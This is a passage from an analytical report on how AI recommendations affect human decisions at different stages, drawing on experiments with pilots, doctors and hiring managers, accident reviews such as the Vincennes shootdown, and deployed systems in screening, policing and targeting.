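Earlier help did not slow the pilots down. After the engine failure, pilots with hints decided 99 seconds faster on average than those without AI, and pilots with hints followed by recommendations decided 119 seconds faster. Pilots with recommendations alone decided 85 seconds faster, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. During the heart attack, pilots who had seen hints beforehand decided 82 seconds faster than those who had only recommendations, again just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues think that the hints let pilots prepare a plan, which the recommendation then confirmed, while the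 others had to check the recommendation from scratch. When Hamburg closed and there was no time pressure, decision times did not differ between the versions.

Zhang concludes that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the process. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the combined version displayed its recommendations as soon as the pilot entered the type of emergency, before the pilot had compared airports for it. The experiment tested whether preparation protects people from a recommendation, and when Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for a different emergency, one that required a quick landing. Some pilots suggested hiding the recommendation until they had made their own choice, which would be a more direct test.

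### Sharing the facts the AI used

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh of Georgia Tech gave people the facts about a situation before asking them to judge an AI's advice. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. Some first looked at the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe. Everyone then saw six charts of the planned descent, made a provisional decision about the landing, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

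The researchers ran the experiment twice with 90 people each time, first with an AI that was always right and then with one that was right 60% of the time. With the unreliable AI, people who had seen the context agreed less often with wrong recommendations, but reported more effort and mental demand. With the perfect AI, people who had seen the context were right more often before they saw its recommendation, but afterwards participants agreed with it about 90% of the time with or without the context.

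*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) then compared context with explanations, using the 60% accurate AI. The explanation was one sentence naming the charts behind the recommendation, such as a risky-looking heating curve. People made the right final decision in about 70% of trials with no help and about 80% with context, an explanation or both. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they finally agreed with the AI. People who had only an explanation changed their answers to match the AI slightly more often than those who had seen the context. Srivastava and Feigh also report that context made people better at identifying the conditions in which the AI failed.

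The difference in over-reliance is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but its F statistic of 3.47 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. That test also compares all four groups, including the one with no help, so it does not establish that context led to less over-reliance than explanations did. The results for the context and no-help groups came from the earlier experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive context or an explanation.

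A larger problem is that the AI failed only in particular weather, and the context included the weather. People without the context could not see what set the failures apart, so the benefit may have come from knowing one decisive fact rather than from receiving help at an earlier stage. An explanation that mentioned the dust storm might have worked just as well. The context groups also learned the AI's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct in the experiment, but a hospital could not count on that.

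### Evidence without a verdict

Miller's proposal, *evaluative AI*, has software help at the interpretation stage. The doctor names a hypothesis, such as heart failure, and the software returns the evidence for and against it, perhaps compared with the evidence for pneumonia. The software may also rule out unlikely diagnoses or suggest ones the doctor has not thought of, but the doctor decides which to explore. Miller wants people to rely on evidence instead of recommendations. The proposal draws on the data-frame theory, and its aim fits that theory well, since contrary evidence might make someone give up a frame.

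*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind for images of possible skin cancers. It expresses evidence as a *weight of evidence*, which is usually the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of each piece of evidence

The pale patch on the breathless patient's X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 4, so its weight for pneumonia is +2 in base-2 logarithms. The note about her vaccine has a ratio of 1/2, so its weight is −1. A doctor who adds these gets +1 and may conclude that she probably has pneumonia. But the prior odds of 0.25 contribute −2, which brings the total to −1, so pneumonia is less likely than not on this evidence. Evidence shown as numbers can therefore still act as a recommendation, and a misleading one if the display leaves out how common the disease is.

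Experiments so far have produced conflicting results about the benefits. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared showing people evidence for and against each hypothesis with giving them recommendations or explanations alone. It scored decisions by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a person gives a hypothesis and the truth (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). A doctor who says 80% for pneumonia scores 0.04 if the patient has it and 0.64 if she does not, so lower is better. People who saw the evidence made better decisions than the other two groups, over-relied on the AI less than people given recommendations, and took about as long.

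In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, by contrast, exploring the evidence took longer and did not improve accuracy. Its likely benefit was a steadier standard of evidence, but even that is uncertain. Compared with the unaided group's criterion of 1.16, the criterion was 0.19 lower among people given only a recommendation and 0.09 lower among people who explored evidence without one. Only the larger shift was significant, but the difference between the two shifts could be chance, since it is only about 1.7 standard errors if the groups varied to a similar degree.

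Adding the exploration tool to a recommendation did not cancel the recommendation's effect. People given both the tool and the recommendation lowered their criterion by 0.21, about as much as those given the recommendation alone. Adding a button for exploring other diagnoses may therefore change little if a hospital keeps "pneumonia is likely" on the screen.

The two experiments may differ on time because reading a prepared list of evidence takes less time than exploring. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the software shows no evidence until a participant asks for it, so researchers can record which hypotheses people look into. A doctor who is wrongly sure that a patient has pneumonia may request only the evidence for pneumonia, and the software would then help confirm the mistake.

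Holmberg and colleagues raise a different objection, that the software usually produces the evidence without the person's involvement. If the software never reads the vaccine note, it will leave the note out of the case against pneumonia, and the doctor may mistake a short list for a weak case. This error is harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis because everything on the list is true.

Language models could make that problem worse, since a model asked for evidence of heart failure may produce a fluent case for that diagnosis whether or not the patient has it. Benk and Miller's experiment does not test this. The help came from GPT-4, a language model, but the researchers prepared its outputs in advance, and participants could not question it. Current models are much more capable, and people usually converse with them.

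### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* leaves the recommendation unchanged but makes people do some of the earlier work before they can use it. Some forms hide the recommendation until the person has answered, and others impose a wait before it appears. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing on decisions about nutrition. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods can reduce over-reliance, but users dislike them and get no help from the AI during the stages they are made to go through alone. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, every pilot accepted the hints, while 11 rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful.

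People who answer first may also reject good advice, as the veterinary radiologists did. The method suits tasks where a person's unaided answer is worth having. A junior doctor who cannot read the X-ray gains little from having to guess before seeing the software's diagnosis.

Organisations often prefer the cheaper option of telling people to check the AI's output. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this in hiring. Despite the title, participants did not have to tick a box to confirm that they had checked. Ninety-three people, mostly students, used a dashboard to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

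One group received basic instructions. Another also read that such systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The warning about errors led to somewhat more checking. For the first job, people who read it opened 15 detailed pages on average, versus 8 in the basic group. But these two groups differed significantly on only one of nine measures of checking for the first job and three of nine for the second. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on any of these measures.

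Neither instruction improved the choices. For the first job, people warned about errors picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants, and people with basic instructions picked 4.10. For the second, the figures were 4.39 and 4.46. The task was easy and left little room to improve, so a harder one might have shown a benefit. Across the sample, people who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, but careful people probably both check more and choose better, whatever their instructions.

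People who had read the warning also rated their decisions more highly. This could be false confidence, which would be a drawback of such warnings. It could also be an effect of the questionnaire, because two of its four items asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked. Someone who opened more pages would score higher on those items without being more confident.

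### When it is better just to follow

All these designs assume that the person has something to add. If a recommendation is accurate enough, the simplest policy is to follow it, and time spent on evidence, hints or provisional answers is wasted or even harmful. In the Mars experiments, people who saw the context were right in about 80% of trials with the 60% accurate AI and about 90% with the perfect one. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 60% and 100%. If people's scores rise in a straight line between those two points, always following the AI becomes the better policy once it is right more than about 87% of the time. This estimate is rough and applies only to this task, but following the AI should also become the better policy at some level of accuracy in other tasks, because people who judge advice for themselves will reject some of it when it is right.

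The software has to be compared with a person who has the best available help. X-ray software that beats an unaided doctor might still do worse than the same doctor with a well-organised record. The software also has to be accurate on the question being decided. Software that is right 95% of the time about whether a patient has pneumonia could still recommend the wrong treatment for a patient who also has heart failure.

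Following recommendations is also a poor policy when the person can know something important that the software does not take into account. The Hanover recommendation was reasonable on the facts in the table. But telling people that software leaves things out does not ensure that they will consider those things themselves. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the software used only the facts in the table, and six of the eight who had only recommendations still overlooked the traffic.

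The harm caused by errors and delays matters too. In an emergency, a fairly good recommendation now may help more than a better decision ten minutes later. But the pilots' times show that a recommendation does not always save time, since people responsible for the outcome may stop to check it. A hospital that wants faster decisions would have to tell doctors that they may act on the recommendation without checking it, and accept responsibility for the patients harmed as a result.

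The choice between these policies matters most in difficult cases. Zhang's thesis describes an online experiment in which 200 people judged a person's profession from a short biography with an AI's help. They relied on the AI less appropriately when the decision was hard. Explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but helped less as the decisions became harder, probably because people need some idea of the answer to tell whether an explanation makes sense. Doctors' reliance on software does little harm if it is also better than they are at difficult X-rays, but if it fails on those X-rays, they will follow it when they most need another source of evidence. Doctors cannot tell which is true from the screen, so the hospital has to find out from past patients whose diagnoses it later confirmed.

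## Evidence from accidents, systems in use and surveys

Airlines, hospitals and navies routinely review decisions that ended badly to find which step failed. Their records cover experienced people doing their own jobs with lives at stake, which few of the experiments do. But nobody controlled what these people saw, and most of the cases didn't involve AI, so the records are mainly useful for finding out which stages fail without it.

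### Assigning an error to a stage

An analyst usually starts from a written account, such as a pilot's report of a near miss or a patient's notes. The analyst works out what the person could have known and done, finds where the account departs from that, and classifies the departure using a coding scheme.

When a case has several departures, the result depends on how the analyst chooses which to code. Suppose the doctor with the breathless patient settles on pneumonia within a minute and so never looks at her ankles. An analyst who codes the missing information puts the error in situation assessment. One who codes the reason it was missing, the quick diagnosis, puts the error in interpretation. An analyst who codes every contributing factor counts both, and a case with six factors then has six times as much influence on the totals as a case with one.

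### Errors in the cockpit

In 1996 Debra Jones and Mica Endsley applied Endsley's three levels to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a US database of voluntary reports from pilots and controllers. They searched it for the term "situational awareness" and classed each error as a failure to perceive information, to comprehend it or to project what would happen next. Perception accounted for 76.3% of the errors, comprehension for 20.3% and projection for 3.4%. In this report's terms, about three-quarters were failures of situation assessment and the rest of interpretation.

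The most common error, at about 35% of the total, was failing to monitor or observe available information. But the perception category also includes cases where information was missing, hard to detect or forgotten. No single remedy would address the whole 76.3%, because a pilot whose instruments never displayed a fact needs better instruments, and one who forgot it needs a reminder.

The study also had no category for poor choices, because its scheme covered only situation awareness. It therefore cannot show that pilots rarely understand a situation and then choose the wrong action. The search term may have biased the sample towards people who already thought of their mistake as a loss of awareness.

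Orasanu and Fischer's two-part model includes choices, and its "situation assessment" includes interpretation. Orasanu and Martin (1998) use the model in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* to sort the ways a crew can go wrong.

| Part of the decision | How the crew goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Situation assessment | They ignore, misread or misdiagnose the cues, or misjudge the risk or the time available |
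| Choosing an action when a rule prescribes one | They do not know the prescribed response, or something about the circumstances keeps them from using it |
| Choosing between several reasonable actions | They think of only one, overlook a constraint or do not consider the consequences |
| Choosing when no suitable action is available | They fail to invent one |

Orasanu and Martin apply the model to a review by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. The review covered 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's behaviour was a cause, and found that tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. The crews often kept to their original plan when conditions suggested a change, for example by continuing a landing when it might have been wiser to climb away and try again.

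Orasanu and Martin suggest four possible reasons: the cues were ambiguous, the crew underestimated the risk, safety conflicted with another goal such as arriving on time, or the crew did not think through the consequences. In their model, the first two belong to situation assessment, while the other two seem to belong to the choice of action. They do not report how many of the 25 accidents fall under each reason, so the paper does not establish whether situation assessment or the choice of action fails more often.

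Counts like these may lean towards situation assessment because errors of that kind are easier to prove. How bad the weather was is usually a matter of fact, so an analyst can show that a crew misjudged it. But if one alternative airport can repair the aircraft and another offers passengers better connections, it is hard to prove that either choice was wrong. A bad choice between reasonable options may therefore never be counted as an error.

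### Gathering or synthesis

Two American studies of diagnostic error appear to disagree about the stage at which doctors fail. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) analysed 100 cases found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers examined the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed every contributing factor. *Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Schiff, Hasan and colleagues, 2009) surveyed doctors at 20 hospital teaching sessions and by mail at two institutions, and classified 583 reported errors by where in the diagnostic process each occurred.

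| | Graber and colleagues | Schiff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentages are of | 320 cognitive factors in 100 cases | 583 reported errors |
| Gathering information | 14% | 64% (tests 44%, history 10%, examination 10%) |
| Putting it together | 83% | 32% |
| Other | 3% (faulty knowledge) | 3% (referral and consultation) |

The studies differ less than the table suggests. In Graber and colleagues' study, the most common single cause was *premature closure*, which means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. If a doctor settles on pneumonia and never orders a heart test, the error could be classified as premature closure in one study and as a failure to order a test in the other. *Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2010) points out that a wrong hypothesis leads to the wrong tests or none. The testing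 category is also broader than situation assessment by a doctor, because it includes laboratories that fail to process or report a result.

Premature closure closely resembles what happened to the flight planners who received a route before they had explored the problem. But these doctors, working in or before 2005, came up with the early answer themselves. If a doctor today reads "pneumonia is likely" and stops looking, an accident report alone is not enough to determine whether the software caused the mistake or the doctor would have stopped at the same point without it.

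Many diagnostic errors do not fit a stage model of one person's decision. If a laboratory loses a blood result, for example, better reasoning about the patient's symptoms may not make up for it. ENTtoday, a trade publication for ear, nose and throat doctors, reports that 28 of Graber and colleagues' 100 cases were due to cognitive errors alone, 19 to system problems alone, such as equipment failure or poor communication, and 46 to both. The other seven were "no-fault" errors, which the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines as errors due to factors outside the control of clinicians and the health system, such as an unusual form of the disease or misleading information from the patient.

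Records also contain little information about what the doctor was thinking. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who came to an emergency department on two consecutive days with chest pain and shortness of breath. Staff diagnosed a respiratory infection each time and sent the patient home. The patient later died, apparently of a blood clot in the lung. The Advisory rightly says only that the physician "may have anchored", because the doctor on the second day may instead have considered a clot and thought it unlikely, or may never have learned something that pointed to one.

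### The Vincennes, stage by stage

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. His team could compare the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked aircraft and displayed them to the crew.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by civilian and military aircraft, while the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. The ship launched its missiles about seven minutes later. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but an operator reported a military code. The investigators thought he had probably picked up the signal of another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still set to the airfield's range after the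 airliner had moved on. Crew members later reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The large screens in the control room did not show its altitude.

Individually, these are failures of situation assessment, but Fogarty's explanation of the altitude reports starts with interpretation. After the military code was reported, members of the crew became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the crew had been warned of possible attacks around the 4 July holiday. Fogarty concluded that an officer relaying tactical information had probably distorted it unconsciously to fit this belief. He called this "scenario fulfillment". An analyst who coded only the wrong altitude would therefore have assigned the error to the wrong stage.

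The captain therefore heard that a fighter was descending towards his ship and ignoring radio warnings. He decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The investigators judged his decision reasonable given what he had been told. However, the captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, decided that the same aircraft was no threat, partly because F-14s were not known to have much ability to attack ships. So believing that the aircraft was an F-14 did not make firing inevitable.

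The Vincennes's combat system recorded the aircraft's altitude correctly, although people often use the case as a warning about trusting machines. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The system's displays did contribute to the accident, because they made the correct altitude hard to notice.

### What accident records leave out

The investigators of the Vincennes incident knew from the start that the aircraft was an airliner, which makes every sign that it was one look more obvious than it was to the ship's crew. Orasanu and Martin give a simpler example of hindsight. One aircraft lands safely in conditions where the wind may shift suddenly, and the next is caught by a shift. Both crews chose to land, so if only the second is said to have made an "error", the difference is luck.

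Accident records also omit the decisions that went well. Suppose 1,000 crews meet bad weather while approaching an airport. Nine hundred continue, and nine of them have accidents. The other 100 turn away, and one has an accident. Crews that continue account for 90% of the accidents, but the risk is 1% either way. These numbers are invented because, as Orasanu and Martin acknowledge, nobody knows how often crews continue in similar conditions and land safely. The same gap affects the evidence on premature closure. The fire commanders Klein studied usually acted on the first option they recognised, and a study of only the fires that went badly could have blamed that habit.

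Orasanu and Martin propose looking for the same cues and thought processes in ASRS reports, most of which describe events that did not end in an accident. That would reduce the influence of bad outcomes, but pilots tend to report flights where they noticed something wrong, so routine decisions would still be missing.

Coders are also likely to find the stages their scheme contains. Jones and Endsley could find only three kinds of error because their scheme had only three levels. Grounded theory can avoid this by deriving the categories from the reports. Irwin and Kelly (2021), in *Airline Pilot Situation Awareness*, used this method on 223 ASRS narratives and still arrived at a model with several stages, which is some evidence that the stages don't just come from the coding scheme. But pilots write these narratives after they know what happened, so the stages could come from how they write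 up the events, a concern similar to Schwenk's about interviews.

### People working with AI

Observing a system in use avoids some of these problems, because researchers can count ordinary decisions as well as disasters. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova did this in 2020 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Software shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. The researchers could later work out the correct scores.

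The workers' decisions moved closer to the software's scores after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had not been told about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, which probably explains the difference. The error was in a forecast, which belongs to interpretation, and the workers could check it against their own situation assessment.

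The data do not show whether workers noticed that a score looked wrong or judged the call themselves and paid the score little attention. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, so a wrong score was not necessarily wrong about the child. Still, the result is a useful balance to experiments in which people know little beyond what they see on the screen.

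The first software widely used in breast screening marked suspicious areas on mammograms, as an aid to situation assessment. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 American mammograms read with or without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without. The software did not improve their accuracy on any measure, although laboratory studies had suggested that it would help.

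Newer systems do better. A 2025 German study led by Nora Eisemann followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The software labelled some examinations as normal before the radiologist read them. It also showed an alert, called the "safety net", if a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious.

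The safety net resembles the experiments in which people answer before seeing advice. It appeared in 3,959 examinations, and radiologists accepted its suggestion in 1,077 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected nearly three-quarters of the warnings, but they did not always keep to their first answer. The figures do not show whether they had overlooked the 204 cancers or had seen them and judged them harmless. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so some of the difference in detection may be due to those choices, although the researchers adjusted for this.

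The Swedish MASAI trial reduces that problem by randomising more than 100,000 women. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Eye-tracking had raised the concern that radiologists look less at unmarked parts of the breast, which could make them miss more cancers. In results published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI was no worse on this measure. Any cancers that radiologists missed because they looked less were therefore too few to outweigh the benefits of the whole arrangement.

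CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that, with the Maven Smart System, about 20 people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work comparable to that of some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known figure for the system. If the output was the same, staff time per target fell by 99%.

The time saving does no harm if staff used to spend those minutes copying coordinates between computers. But if they spent some of them checking whether a building was still in military use, or arguing over what a group of vehicles was doing, the saving reduced the time for situation assessment and interpretation. The figure does not include how many targets were wrong or how many suggestions people rejected. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers. Those percentages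 come from a press report about an earlier version, and they measure object recognition, not the quality of the final targeting decisions.

### Official findings and press claims

Public findings about specific failures are easier to find in law and policing than in war. In June 2025 the High Court in London examined a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 legal sources, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for some of his research, and his solicitor had relied on that research without checking it. In a second case before the court, a barrister denied using generative AI to find invented citations, but the court concluded that she had either used it or included fake citations deliberately.

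A case from Birmingham is more informative about the stages of decision-making. In 2025 West Midlands Police gave advice that led to a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a football match. The advice mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI for this work, but admitted in January 2026 that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's evidence and criticised the force for confirmation bias.

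The nonexistent match entered the process during situation assessment, and a search of old fixtures would have exposed the error. But if the force was already looking for evidence to support a ban, as the criticism suggests, it had less reason to check a claim that helped its case. If so, the officers' preferred decision influenced what they accepted as fact, and the software didn't have to recommend anything for that to happen.

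Press claims about military systems rarely get this kind of official examination. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its anonymous sources said officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. If true, that would leave little time for interpretation. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Outsiders cannot tell how much checking took place without access to the records.

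### What people think is fair in court

In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) asked people in Lithuania how much of a judge's work a computer should do. For each of the four classes in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, respondents chose which of five levels of automation, from none to full, they thought would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases.

| Stage | Low | Intermediate | High | Full |
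|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The computer gathers and displays information and offers filters | It also highlights what is relevant | It filters and prioritises what the judge sees | It does all this and displays nothing |
| Information analysis | It makes predictions, and the judge interprets the data | It interprets the data too, while the judge keeps watch | It shows the judge a result only in certain circumstances | It does not show the result |
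| Decision selection | It ranks the options, but the judge's own ranking takes priority | It ranks them alone and shows the results with reasons | It shows a shortened list without reasons | It does not show the ranking |
| Implementation | It acts after the judge approves | It gives the judge a limited time to veto | It acts, and the judge can override it afterwards | It acts and allows no intervention |

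The results cover 269 people who answered in May and June 2021. The researchers recruited them through a legal news site, universities, Facebook groups and personal contacts, so the sample does not represent the population. About a fifth worked in law, and just over half had some experience of court, mostly as witnesses, litigants or lawyers.

For information acquisition, 40% chose the intermediate level, compared with 17% to 21% for each of the other stages, where the low level was most popular. On the five-point scale, people preferred about half a point less automation for analysis, selection and implementation than for acquisition. Their preferences for the three later stages did not differ significantly from one another.

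Barysė and Sarel offer several explanations. People use search engines every day and may be comfortable with a computer that finds information. They may also expect a judge to look for evidence that supports a first impression, and think that a computer would search more fairly.

The wording of the levels suggests a simpler explanation. At the intermediate level of acquisition, the computer highlights relevant information and the judge still does everything else. At the intermediate level of implementation, the computer acts unless the judge stops it in time. Someone who wants the judge to stay in charge could reasonably choose "intermediate" for acquisition and "low" for implementation, even if they trusted the computer equally at both stages.

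Lawyers wanted even less automation of implementation than other people did, by a further 0.29 points. Barysė and Sarel suggest lawyers may distrust the technology from experience or may want to protect their income. The difference is uncertain. The paper's text gives a p-value below 0.005, but the estimate is only about 1.9 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.05.

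The survey measured people's opinions, not how often decisions are wrong. Respondents did not use a system or judge a case, and a procedure that people consider fair can still produce wrong verdicts. The results matter to courts that need public trust, but courts cannot use them to determine where automation would do least harm.

### Where the blame falls

Aviation reports mostly attribute errors to situation assessment, while diagnostic studies attribute them to either information gathering or synthesis, depending on what the coders count. In the experiments, however, wrong advice about what to do was more harmful than wrong information, which suggests that selection is the risky stage to automate.

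Both results can be true because they answer different questions. Accident analysts ask at which stage the person's decision went wrong, while experimenters ask which kind of machine output does the most damage. If a doctor reads a recommendation to prescribe antibiotics and then doesn't examine the patient's ankles, an experimenter would blame the recommendation, while an analyst working from the patient's notes would record an incomplete examination. Backward influence, here of the recommendation on the examination, would produce this mismatch.

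But the aviation and diagnostic studies described errors people made without AI advice, so the mismatch is not evidence of backward influence. To find out whether advice adds to those errors, investigators would need records of when a recommendation appeared and what the person examined before and after it. X-ray software could log when it displays its output, but someone would still have to note when the doctor looked at the patient's ankles.
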